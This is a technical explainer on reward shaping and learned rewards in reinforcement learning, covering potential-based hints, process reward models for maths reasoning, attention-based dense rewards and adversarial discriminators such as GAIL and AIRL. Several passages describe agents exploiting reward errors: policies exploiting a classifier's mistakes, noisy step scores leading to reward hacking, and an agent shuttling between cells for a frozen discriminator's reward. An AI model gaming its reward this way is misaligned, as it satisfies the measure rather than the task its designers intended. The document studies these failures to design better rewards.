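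The error appeared on a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best policy, even with extra exploration. The corrected method did, but it learned more slowly than ordinary learning when the advice was good. The updates made Φ more and more negative for advised actions, so adding the latest value back discouraged those actions.

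How fast a hint can safely change is still an open question. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods and lists the relation between adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

### Fading the hints out

A simpler way to protect the best policy is to withdraw the advice before training ends. Behboudian and colleagues do this with policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the task's reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of estimates from the task and another from the advice, and adds the two when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0.

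In the researchers' tests, PIES found the best policy on the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice, it beat ordinary learning on the small grid, a 20-by-20 grid and CartPole. But they tuned how quickly the advice faded to suit its quality. On the small grid, the best setting removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune the fading this way.

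Fading can also come too early. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely score without help. They gave the agent an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and used a modified form of PIES to fade it to zero by the halfway point of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus ran out and did not recover. In theory, fading the bonus left the best policy unchanged, but without the bonus this agent could not reach that policy or even keep what it had learned.

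A method that applied the potential rule strictly did worse still. It took back all the exploration bonuses with a penalty at the last step of each episode, so that the discounted sum of bonuses and penalty was zero. Taking back a reward from the first of N steps requires a penalty 1/γᴺ⁻¹ times as large at the last step, or about 23,000 times as large when γ is 0.99 and N is 1,000. The penalties overwhelmed training, and the agent never scored a point.

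Forbes and colleagues argue that the total hint reward can differ between actions, as long as good actions still look good and bad actions still look bad. Their method estimates the return from the game's own reward separately from the return from hints. If an action is worse than the current policy by the game's own reward, the method lowers the hint reward until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good, the method raises the hint reward where necessary. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles on a stable policy.

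Because early estimates are poor, one version phases in these corrections gradually. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the plain exploration bonus (p = 0.038). The evidence is modest because it comes from one game and the best of three versions, but it suggests that the potential rule is stricter than it needs to be.

### Learning the potential

The drawback of the ideal potential V* is that anyone who knows it has more or less solved the task. It becomes more useful if an agent faces many similar tasks and can learn an approximation of V* on some of them. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a family of tasks so that a single update could adapt it to any of them. They then used the network's estimate of each state's value as the potential on new tasks.

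One family of tasks was CartPole with poles of different lengths. Training covered 500 rounds of ten tasks each. On 40 new poles, the adapted network reached the maximum score of 200 after 4 updates, while a standard method that started from the same network but had no shaping needed 8. Zou and colleagues then gave the learned potential to new agents with untrained networks, and these agents also learned much faster than without it. This was true even when the agents could apply any amount of force and the potential came from tasks with only two possible pushes. The results were similar on grid mazes, after training on 800 open maps or 4,000 maps with obstacles.

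These comparisons leave out the training needed to learn the potential, so the method is worthwhile only if the potential is reused on enough new tasks. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't depend on the quality of the network, because once the potential is fixed, its errors cancel along with the rest of its values. Errors in a learned reward without this potential-based form can change which policy is best.

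A language model can also supply the potential. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a model split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They argue that using this score as a potential preserves the best policy no matter how wrong the scores are, but they don't claim that it speeds up learning. This protection would be valuable, since their planner found only 54.8% of the correct subgoals on 20 small grid-world tasks.

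Their construction doesn't quite provide this protection. Each step's reward uses the same subgoal in both potentials, but after the agent completes a subgoal, the next step subtracts the new subgoal's score. If the finished subgoal scored 1 and the new one scores 0, the terms no longer cancel and the agent keeps the difference. Using the new subgoal's score for the state the agent arrives in would fix this.

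Their numerical check, on a task with three states, also seems not to set the final state's potential to zero. With a constant potential of 1, the best return should fall from 0.9 to −0.1, but they report 0.71, which is what you get if the final state keeps its potential of 1. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests. But if the potential were −2 everywhere, including the final state, going round in circles would return 1.53 and finishing only 1.28.

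*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to mathematical reasoning. A kind of process reward model estimates how much each step changes the probability that a separate "prover" policy, completing the solution from that point, will reach a correct answer. This change is the step's reward. Suppose the estimated probability starts at 0.2, moves to 0.5 and then 0.4, and ends at 1 with a correct answer. The three steps earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8, the final result minus the first estimate.

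This is the potential rule with γ equal to 1, except that the last potential is the result itself instead of zero. If the training algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole answer and the last estimate always matches the verifier, errors in the intermediate estimates cancel. The sum is then a second copy of the final reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the best policy stays the same. If the algorithm credits each step only with its own progress, the errors don't cancel, and a step that the model overrates will continue to receive too much reward.

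## The case for a dense reward learned in advance

Potential-based hints are safe even when they are wrong, but they don't help algorithms that compare only whole answers. The designer can instead reward the agent directly for each good step, but then errors in the reward matter. To do this, the designer can train a model on data from earlier attempts to recognize good steps, then freeze it and use its output as the reward.

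Suppose someone has recorded 1,000 runs by other agents in the corridor, and some of those runs reached cell 10. A model fitted to these runs would predict that success is more likely the further right an agent gets. A new agent that received the model's score after each move could start learning before its first success. Designers can collect the data once and use it for many training runs, and they can test the frozen model before they train a policy on it.

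Researchers have built such dense rewards from labels on individual steps, from classifiers of success and failure, and from a single final score spread over the tokens of an answer.

### Step labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step of a model's solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team favoured solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model must have rated at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

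The trained model outputs the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 scores 0.60, and if one of those steps drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06.

The team used these scores to pick one solution from many, and solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

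The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained all the small reward models on the same solutions and used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Some small models received a label for each step, some a label for the whole solution, and some only a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large model also beat the answer check, which accepts bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Part of the advantage of step labels over answer checking therefore came from more accurate labels, and the rest from knowing where the mistake was.

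High accuracy on step labels can be misleading. In a sample of PRM800K test data used in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), only 129 of 1,152 steps contained errors, so a model that approved every step would be right 89% of the time.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that step scores are good for choosing among finished solutions. Training is a harder test, because the policy changes its solutions in response to the scores.

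### One label from eight continuations

Human labels are expensive, especially for difficult mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with extra samples from a language model. They count a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it. Labelling one step works like this:

1. A "completer" model receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
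2. It finishes the solution eight times.
3. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer.
4. The soft label is the share of correct answers. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the problem is to find how many usable pencils are in three boxes of 12 if five pencils are broken. The solution starts with "3 × 12 = 36", and seven of the eight continuations reach the right answer, 31. The soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. The next step is "36 + 5 = 41". Seven continuations now end at 41, but one corrects the mistake and reaches 31. The soft label falls to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, which marks the wrong step as correct.

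Hard labels become more lenient with more continuations. If the completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a bad step, at least one continuation will succeed 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate. As the number of continuations rose, hard labels became less accurate, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. The team still trained on hard labels from eight continuations, because they were easier to use in standard language-model training and the choice made little difference to the resulting reward model.

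These labels measure a step's value, meaning its chance of leading to a correct final answer, while PRM800K's measure its correctness, a distinction Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A correct step may therefore be labelled 0 if the completer can't carry out the approach it begins. The method replaces the human labellers, but it still needs a verifier with a reference answer for every problem.

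It also takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. At six steps per solution, that would be about 21 million continuations, though they say this still costs much less than human labelling.

### What step rewards added in training

Wang and colleagues then used their reward model to train two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, giving a reward at the end of every reasoning step. One baseline was PPO with a single score from an outcome reward model at the end of the solution. For another, they sampled eight answers per question and fine-tuned the policy on the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

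| Training | LLaMA2-7B: GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B: MATH | Mistral-7B: GSM8K | Mistral-7B: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO, one learned score at the end | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO, a learned score at each step | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did best in every column, but by only 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points over the single final score, which had already produced more than 60% of the total gain. Both PPO versions used learned rewards, so the comparison is better evidence about step-level feedback than about learning the reward. No run used the answer check itself as the reward, although the team needed that check to make its labels. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a learned step reward is better than the plain verifier that DeepSeek later used.

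*Rewarding Progress*, from the previous section, bases the reward on how much a step changes the estimated value, whereas Math-Shepherd scores the step itself. If an algorithm adds up positive scores, extra steps can increase the total reward.

The experiments also suggest that a reward model learned once can become outdated. Before PPO, choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions by step scores solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the step scores did slightly worse than the vote, at 41.1% against 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy. They also found that small reward models did worse than a majority vote at judging a larger model's solutions. A designer who wants to freeze the reward model therefore needs one that can still judge the policy well at the end of training.

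### Newer process reward models

Since 2023, much of the work has gone into reducing the work needed to label steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to look for the first mistake in a solution. If continuations from the middle of the solution can still succeed, the mistake probably comes later, and if none do, it probably comes earlier. For a solution split into 16 pieces, this takes about four rounds of continuations instead of 16. The pieces can be any runs of consecutive tokens, which partly answers DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies process rewards to mathematics problems with images, describes labelling by tree search as the most effective approach for multi-step mathematics.

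ImplicitPRM, which Liu and colleagues describe, does without step labels altogether. It trains a language model on labels for whole answers and defines the reward as

r = β log( π(step) / π_ref(step) )

where π is the trained model's probability of writing the step, π_ref is the reference model's probability and β is a constant. A step gets a positive reward if training has made it more likely.

A model that classifies each step separately may also give a high score to a later step that depends on an earlier mistake, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Some newer models condition each step's score on the steps before it, or train it partly on the estimates for later steps. Others, such as StepWiser (2025), write out an analysis before scoring, which makes the scores easier to understand but slower to produce.

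Continuation-based labels don't work for open-ended proofs, which have no final answer to compare. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead bases its step labels on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned step scorer with a program that checks each step against a declared specification. It argues that process reward models, like learned rewards for whole answers, can be gamed and are hard to inspect. But it notes that a single action by an agent is often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so its quality has to be estimated from what eventually happens. Learned step rewards seem most useful for tasks like this, where nobody can write a program to check each step.

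The evidence that process rewards help train policies is still weaker than the evidence that they help choose answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at selection and search in multi-step reasoning, if the step scores are reliable. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking, perhaps because there are too few step labels. DeepSeek had earlier reached a similar view.

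### A reward learned from successes and failures

The training data for a robot's reward can be whole attempts at a task, sorted by how far each one got. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) divides a task into stages and trains a separate classifier for each. To open a cabinet door, for example, the robot has to grasp the handle, pull the door far enough and then let it come to rest. The designer writes simple yes-or-no tests for whether the robot has reached each of these points.

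The classifier for stage k learns to distinguish attempts that got beyond that stage from attempts that did not. An attempt that grasps the handle but never opens the door is a success for the first classifier and a failure for the second. The reward for arriving in a state s′ at stage k is

R(s′) = k + α tanh( f_k(s′) )

where f_k is the classifier's output and α is 1/3. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1. The reward is therefore between −0.33 and 0.33 while the robot approaches the handle, and between 0.67 and 1.33 once it has grasped it. Even a badly wrong classifier cannot make an earlier stage pay more per step than a later one.

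Mu and colleagues train the classifiers alongside a policy rather than on a fixed dataset. They train this policy on one set of objects and add 100 to 200 demonstrations for each type of task, though the method can work without any. They then freeze the classifiers and use the reward to train new policies from scratch on different objects. The learning algorithm, SAC, uses this reward in the targets for its value estimates, and the policy learns from those estimates.

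The simulated tests covered three types of task:

- **Pick and place:** the team learned the reward on 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600.
- **Turning on a faucet:** 10 faucets for learning and 50 for reuse.
- **Opening a cabinet door:** 4 doors for learning and 6 for reuse.

In all three, the learned reward did better than a reward equal to the stage number k alone, a useful baseline because it uses the same stage tests but no classifiers. The learned reward also roughly matched the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on pick-and-place and faucets. For the cabinet doors, the hand-written reward had taken over 100 lines of code and more than a month of work, while the stage tests took seven lines. Learning the reward therefore mainly saved human work, since a good hand-written reward was at least as effective.

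Another baseline, ORIL, learned its classifier entirely from a fixed set of demonstrations and random attempts. Policies trained with this classifier as the reward never succeeded, because they could exploit its errors in situations the data didn't cover. A reward learned in advance may therefore be unreliable if no policy is used to test it.

The number of stages also mattered. On pick-and-place, using two stages instead of three still worked, but more slowly. With only one, the first policy learned the task, but the frozen reward could not train new policies on new objects. Loosening the test for "object is at the goal" from 2.5 to 10 centimetres made little difference. The approach looks promising for families of similar tasks with clear intermediate stages, but we can't tell from these experiments how well it works on tasks without them.

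Mu and colleagues left out cabinets with a single door because a robot can open them by kicking the side. The robot easily learns this shortcut from a sparse reward, without anyone having to think of it beforehand.

### Spreading one score over the answer

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns a preference model's single score into a dense reward without new labels. The preference model is a transformer, a neural network that uses attention weights to control how much each token contributes to its calculations. The method takes the last layer's weights at the point where the model produces its score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them so that the weights on the answer's tokens add up to 1. Each token in the answer then receives a share of the score equal to its weight.

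If an answer scores 6 and its four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.6, 3, 1.8 and 0.6. A parameter β can keep part of the score as a final reward. With β at 0.5, the tokens receive half these amounts and the last one gets an extra 3. PPO uses the token rewards in place of the single final reward, along with the usual KL penalty. The simplest baseline splits the score evenly, giving each token 1.5 regardless of how much it mattered.

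Chan and colleagues tested this on film reviews written by GPT-2, summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model and dialogue by a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Single final reward | Uniform split | Attention-based split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
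| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The attention weights clearly helped with reviews, where the uniform split did worse than a single final reward. In dialogue, the uniform split achieved about 86% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward out. For summaries, the differences were too small to tell the methods apart.

The team also made GPT-2 write reviews of different lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, runs with a single final reward became less stable and often lost a good policy after finding it. The runs that didn't fail did about as well as those with shorter reviews. Training remained stable with all the dense rewards, including the uniform split. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for better PPO settings, so some of these failures may have been avoidable.

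These scores come from the same preference model that provided the reward, so they don't show that the answers were better. But an automatic judge, AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred the dialogue model trained with attention-based rewards 69% of the time over the one trained with a single final reward. One likely reason is that PPO's value network had much smaller prediction errors with dense rewards. Splitting the final reward into dense rewards makes no difference to GRPO if it compares only the total rewards of whole answers, because the totals stay the same.

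Chan and colleagues argue that their method follows the potential rule and so leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof doesn't cover β = 1, the setting that gave the highest reward in their tests. Whole answers still rank the same at β = 1, because the shares always add up to the original score. But PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it, which assumes that later tokens can't change earlier rewards. In this method they can, because the model calculates all the shares after the answer is complete. Suppose an answer could end in two ways. One gives a total score of 6 with 20% of the attention on the ending, and the other gives 5 with 50%. At β = 1 the endings receive 1.2 and 2.5, so the update can favour the worse answer. Setting β below 1 reduces this problem by keeping part of the score at the end. With β at 0.5, the better ending receives 3.6 and the worse one 3.75,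 and with β at 0.4 the better ending receives more.

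## The case for a discriminator trained alongside the policy

A reward model frozen before training has learned only from older behaviour. By the end of reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd's step scores no longer beat a majority vote, and policies exploited the ORIL classifier's errors. A designer can periodically collect new data and retrain the reward model. The fourth view makes this retraining part of the algorithm, which keeps refitting the reward to the policy's latest behaviour.

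Collecting new human labels for every round would be slow and expensive. A discriminator doesn't need them, because the algorithm can label each example automatically by whether it came from the policy or from the reference behaviour.

### The loop in generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version of this loop, usually called GAIL. The agent has recordings of an expert but receives no reward from the task and cannot ask the expert for more examples.

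The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small mistakes take this policy into states the expert never visited, where it is likely to make more. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it, but many of its algorithms have to run reinforcement learning again for each candidate reward. GAIL alternates between small updates to the reward and the policy:

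1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes.
2. The discriminator D, a network that reads a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, takes a training step towards 1 on the expert's state-action pairs and towards 0 on the policy's.
3. The algorithm turns the output into a reward for each step, r = −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. The policy takes one reinforcement learning step on this reward, with a limit on how far it can move.
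5. The loop starts again with the updated policy.

The training in step 2 is ordinary classification with a cross-entropy loss, which means maximising

E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where each E is an average over that party's state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, so D and 1 − D change places in their formulas. An action with D at 0.1 earns a reward of 0.11, one at 0.5 earns 0.69 and one at 0.9 earns 2.30. These rewards are never negative, which can affect whether the agent prefers long or short episodes.

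Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator, with one held fixed while the other trains. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that as the policy improves, its imitation becomes harder for the discriminator to detect.

### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the discriminator could choose its output separately for every state-action pair. Let e be the expert's density for one pair, meaning the share of the expert's steps on which that state and action occur together, and let p be the policy's. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of both, this pair contributes

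e log D + p log(1 − D)

to the objective. The derivative with respect to D is e/D − p/(1 − D), which is zero when

D = e / (e + p)

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, state the same formula. Substituting it into the reward gives log(1 + e/p), so the reward for an action increases with how often the expert takes it relative to the policy. In practice the network estimates e/p from samples, without requiring either density.

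In the corridor with its ten-step limit, an expert who always walks right takes each of the ten steps once per episode, so e is 0.1 for each step. The table compares this expert with an untrained policy that moves left or right at random.

| State and action | Expert's share e | Policy's share p | Best D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0, left | 0 | 0.208 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 0, right | 0.1 | 0.208 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
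| Cell 5, right | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 2.38 |
| Cell 9, right | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 6.93 |

Every step left gets no reward and every step right gets a positive reward, so the agent can start learning before it first reaches cell 10. D is below one half for the step right from cell 0, even though the expert takes that step too, because the untrained policy spends about 42% of its time in cell 0 and so takes the step more often than the expert does.

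The rewards change as the policy learns. Once it steps right 90% of the time, it crosses the corridor in 35% of episodes. The best D for the last step is then 0.74, and the reward for that step falls from 6.93 to 1.35. If the policy matches the expert perfectly, e equals p and D is one half for every pair they visit. Every action then earns the same reward, log 2, or 0.69. A falling reward can therefore mean that training is working.

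### What retraining prevents

Suppose the designer freezes the discriminator from the table and trains a new agent on it, with γ at 1 and a step limit of 100. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 27.5. But the agent could instead walk to cell 9 and then move back and forth between cells 9 and 8, collecting 5.84 for each step right from cell 8. It would have about 283 by the step limit without ever reaching the goal.

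Training the discriminator on this behaviour closes the loophole without the designer having to find it first. The step right from cell 8 now makes up 46% of the agent's steps but still only 10% of the expert's, so its reward drops to 0.20. The last step into cell 10, which the expert takes and the agent avoids, has a D close to 1 and a very large reward.

This correction pulls the policy back towards the expert's behaviour rather than towards completing the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) that imitation learning is generally not meant to outperform the expert, although some methods try to improve on poor demonstrations. If the expert in the corridor always bumped into the wall first, a perfect imitator would do the same.

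A classifier trained alongside a policy can also sometimes be frozen. Mu and colleagues could freeze their stage classifiers because successful attempts still differ from failed ones no matter how good the policy becomes. But a discriminator that separates expert behavior from the policy's behavior loses its signal once the two are alike.

### How well GAIL imitates

With the optimal discriminator, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's densities over states and actions. This divergence is zero only when the densities are equal. Two different policies cannot have the same densities, so a policy that brings the divergence to zero copies the expert exactly.

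Exactly matching a small set of recordings would be a poor goal, because the policy would have to avoid every state and action the recordings happened to miss. A discriminator network helps by giving similar outputs to similar state-action pairs.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert for each task with reinforcement learning on the task's true reward, then recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance at all dataset sizes. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Behavioural cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL on Reacher, a two-jointed arm task.

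GAIL reduced the amount of expert data needed, but it still required about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a behaviourally cloned policy to speed up learning.

The other two baselines are more useful for judging what caused the gains. Like GAIL, both refitted a reward after each batch of behaviour and then updated the policy with the same algorithm, but their rewards were simple combinations of features chosen in advance. On the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both did worse than choosing actions at random. GAIL's advantage over these methods therefore came from its more flexible reward, not from retraining, which all three shared. The experiments didn't include a frozen discriminator, so they didn't measure how much retraining itself contributed.

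### Recovering a reward that can be reused

After successful training, GAIL leaves the designer with a good policy but no useful reward, because the ideal discriminator outputs one half everywhere. This is a problem if the robot's body or surroundings later change and it has to learn again. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the loop but gave the discriminator a particular form:

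D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of the action, which the algorithm can calculate, and f is the learned part. Their method, called AIRL, gives the policy the reward

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a | s)

When D is one half, exp(f) equals π(a | s). Suppose the expert steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and the policy has learned to do the same. D is then one half for both actions, but f is −0.11 for stepping right and −2.30 for stepping left, so f still indicates which action the expert prefers.

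This f is tied to the environment in which the expert acted. If someone rewired the corridor so that the action "left" moved the agent right, f would still favour the action "right" and the agent would stay near cell 0. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the same form as a potential-based hint, but AIRL learns h so that the designer can discard it later. It should capture which states lead towards a reward, so that g describes only which states are rewarding in themselves. The designer can then train a new policy on g alone.

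Fu and colleagues prove that this works in deterministic environments if the true reward depends only on the state and the possible moves connect the states suitably. At the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the true value function plus a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for g. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, but it can change whether ending an episode early is worthwhile if the agent is able to do so.

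In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. After Fu and colleagues changed where the actions led, a new policy trained on that reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that could also depend on the action did little better than random.

They also taught the ant to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The new policy learned to turn the ant around and crawl forwards on its hind legs. The recovered reward clearly transferred, but the policy's average score over five runs was 130.3, less than half the 315.5 reached by a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's original policy scored −58.8 on the damaged ant, but it was not retrained on the new body, so the comparison is uneven.

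When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well. Fu and colleagues also tried a discriminator on these tasks that judged whole episodes instead of single steps. With 50 demonstrations, it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the policy trained with it scored −670.7, compared with 1,839.8 for AIRL with a reward that could depend on actions. Fu and colleagues think this discriminator overfitted. It had only 50 expert examples to learn from, while a single-step discriminator could use every step in those demonstrations.

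### Imitating the agent's own best attempts

A task with a sparse reward may have no expert to copy, but the agent's own attempts vary in quality. Zhu and colleagues used this variation to improve on mediocre demonstrations. Whenever the agent's total reward for an episode exceeded that of the worst demonstration, they added the episode to the demonstration set. The demonstrations that the agent imitated therefore got better as the agent improved.

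Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *DIRECT*, start without any demonstrations. Their method keeps a buffer of the agent's highest-scoring past behaviour and trains a discriminator to distinguish it from current behaviour. The policy, trained with PPO, receives

r* = χD + (1 − χ)r

where r is the task's own reward and χ sets the mixture. The experiments used χ = 0.5 when the task's reward was dense and χ = 1 when it was sparse. In the sparse tests, the policy was therefore trained entirely on the discriminator's output. The task's reward still had an indirect effect, because it determined which behaviour entered the buffer. The discriminator also reads the return as an input, so it could give higher rewards to every step of a high-scoring episode without working out which steps mattered.

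The tests took place on a small grid where the agent had to reach a target without touching lava. Reaching the target paid 50, touching lava cost 50 and each step cost 1, with a limit of 100 steps. The best possible return was 42. In the sparse version, the agent received the total only at the end. Altmann and colleagues ran each method eight times for up to a million steps:

- **Dense reward:** PPO alone found optimal policies after about 200,000 steps on average, and DIRECT after about 350,000. Two older algorithms did badly, with A2C stuck near −60 and DQN near −90. Self-imitation learning (SIL), which trains the policy directly on its good past actions, also got stuck near −60.
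- **Sparse reward:** All eight DIRECT runs came close to the optimum in under 650,000 steps. The other four methods averaged about −100, the score for wandering until time runs out.

The discriminator slowed learning when the task already provided good guidance, but helped a lot when it didn't. One likely reason is that a rare success stays in the buffer and can affect many later updates, whereas plain PPO discards each batch after brief use.

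The comparison with SIL is of limited use because Altmann and colleagues describe SIL as an extension of A2C, and both SIL and A2C failed even with dense rewards. SIL also stores good attempts, so PPO with SIL would have been a better test of whether the discriminator is useful or whether storing good attempts is enough.

DIRECT also can't distinguish a good attempt from the least bad of several failures. Crashing into lava after five steps scores −55, while wandering scores −100, so until some episode reaches the target, the agent may learn from the buffer to crash quickly. As with other terminal rewards, the agent still has to find its first success by accident.

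When Altmann and colleagues moved the lava to block the old route, none of the trained policies could reach the target without more training. After further training with the dense reward, DIRECT reached an average return of about 10 out of a possible 40, while the others stayed around −50. With the sparse reward, DIRECT and SIL both reached about 10, but DIRECT learned faster.

### Using recorded movement to set a style

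In character animation and robotics, designers can combine a learned imitation reward with a fixed task reward. A reward for walking at a certain speed is easy to write, but a policy may earn it with a jerky or unnatural gait. Writing a formula for natural movement is much harder than collecting recordings of it.

An adversarial motion prior is a discriminator trained on motion recordings. It learns to distinguish short transitions between recorded poses from those the policy produces. The policy receives a weighted sum of the discriminator's reward and a hand-written task reward, so it can pursue a new goal while moving in a style similar to the recordings, even if they don't show the task.

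Motion recordings usually contain poses but not the motor commands that produced them, so this discriminator compares successive states instead of states and actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call learning from such data implicit imitation and describe its growth as one of the most significant recent trends in the field. For recordings that include actions, they name adversarial methods and behavioural cloning as the two main approaches.

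Errors in the discriminator are less serious when a separate task reward still favours reaching the goal. But the designer has to choose how to weight the two rewards. Too much weight on style can make the policy ignore the task, and too little can bring back the unnatural gait.

### A token-level discriminator for reasoning

Language models can also learn from expert demonstrations in the form of worked solutions. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted the adversarial loop to this setting in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their discriminator takes a solution and outputs a probability D at each token, which they convert into the reward log D − log(1 − D). A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.20, 0.5 gives 0 and 0.1 gives −2.20.

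Labelling every expert solution as good and every policy solution as bad would mostly teach the discriminator to recognise the expert's writing style, so Fanconi and colleagues also label a policy solution as good if it reaches the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of expert solutions altered to contain errors. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, comparing final answers raised accuracy from 31% to 56%, even without the altered copies.

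The experiment compared three versions of the discriminator, which scored only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. The policy was trained with GRPO, and the discriminator received three updates for each policy update. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems the policy solved with each version and with two other training methods.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
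|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| Discriminator, last token | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| Discriminator, every fifteenth token | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| Discriminator, every token | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Fixed answer check | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Fanconi and colleagues also used two other datasets, one of medical questions and one covering many academic subjects. The last-token version beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. By their count, it was also the best of the three discriminators in seven. They attribute the instability of the densest version to errors on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier.

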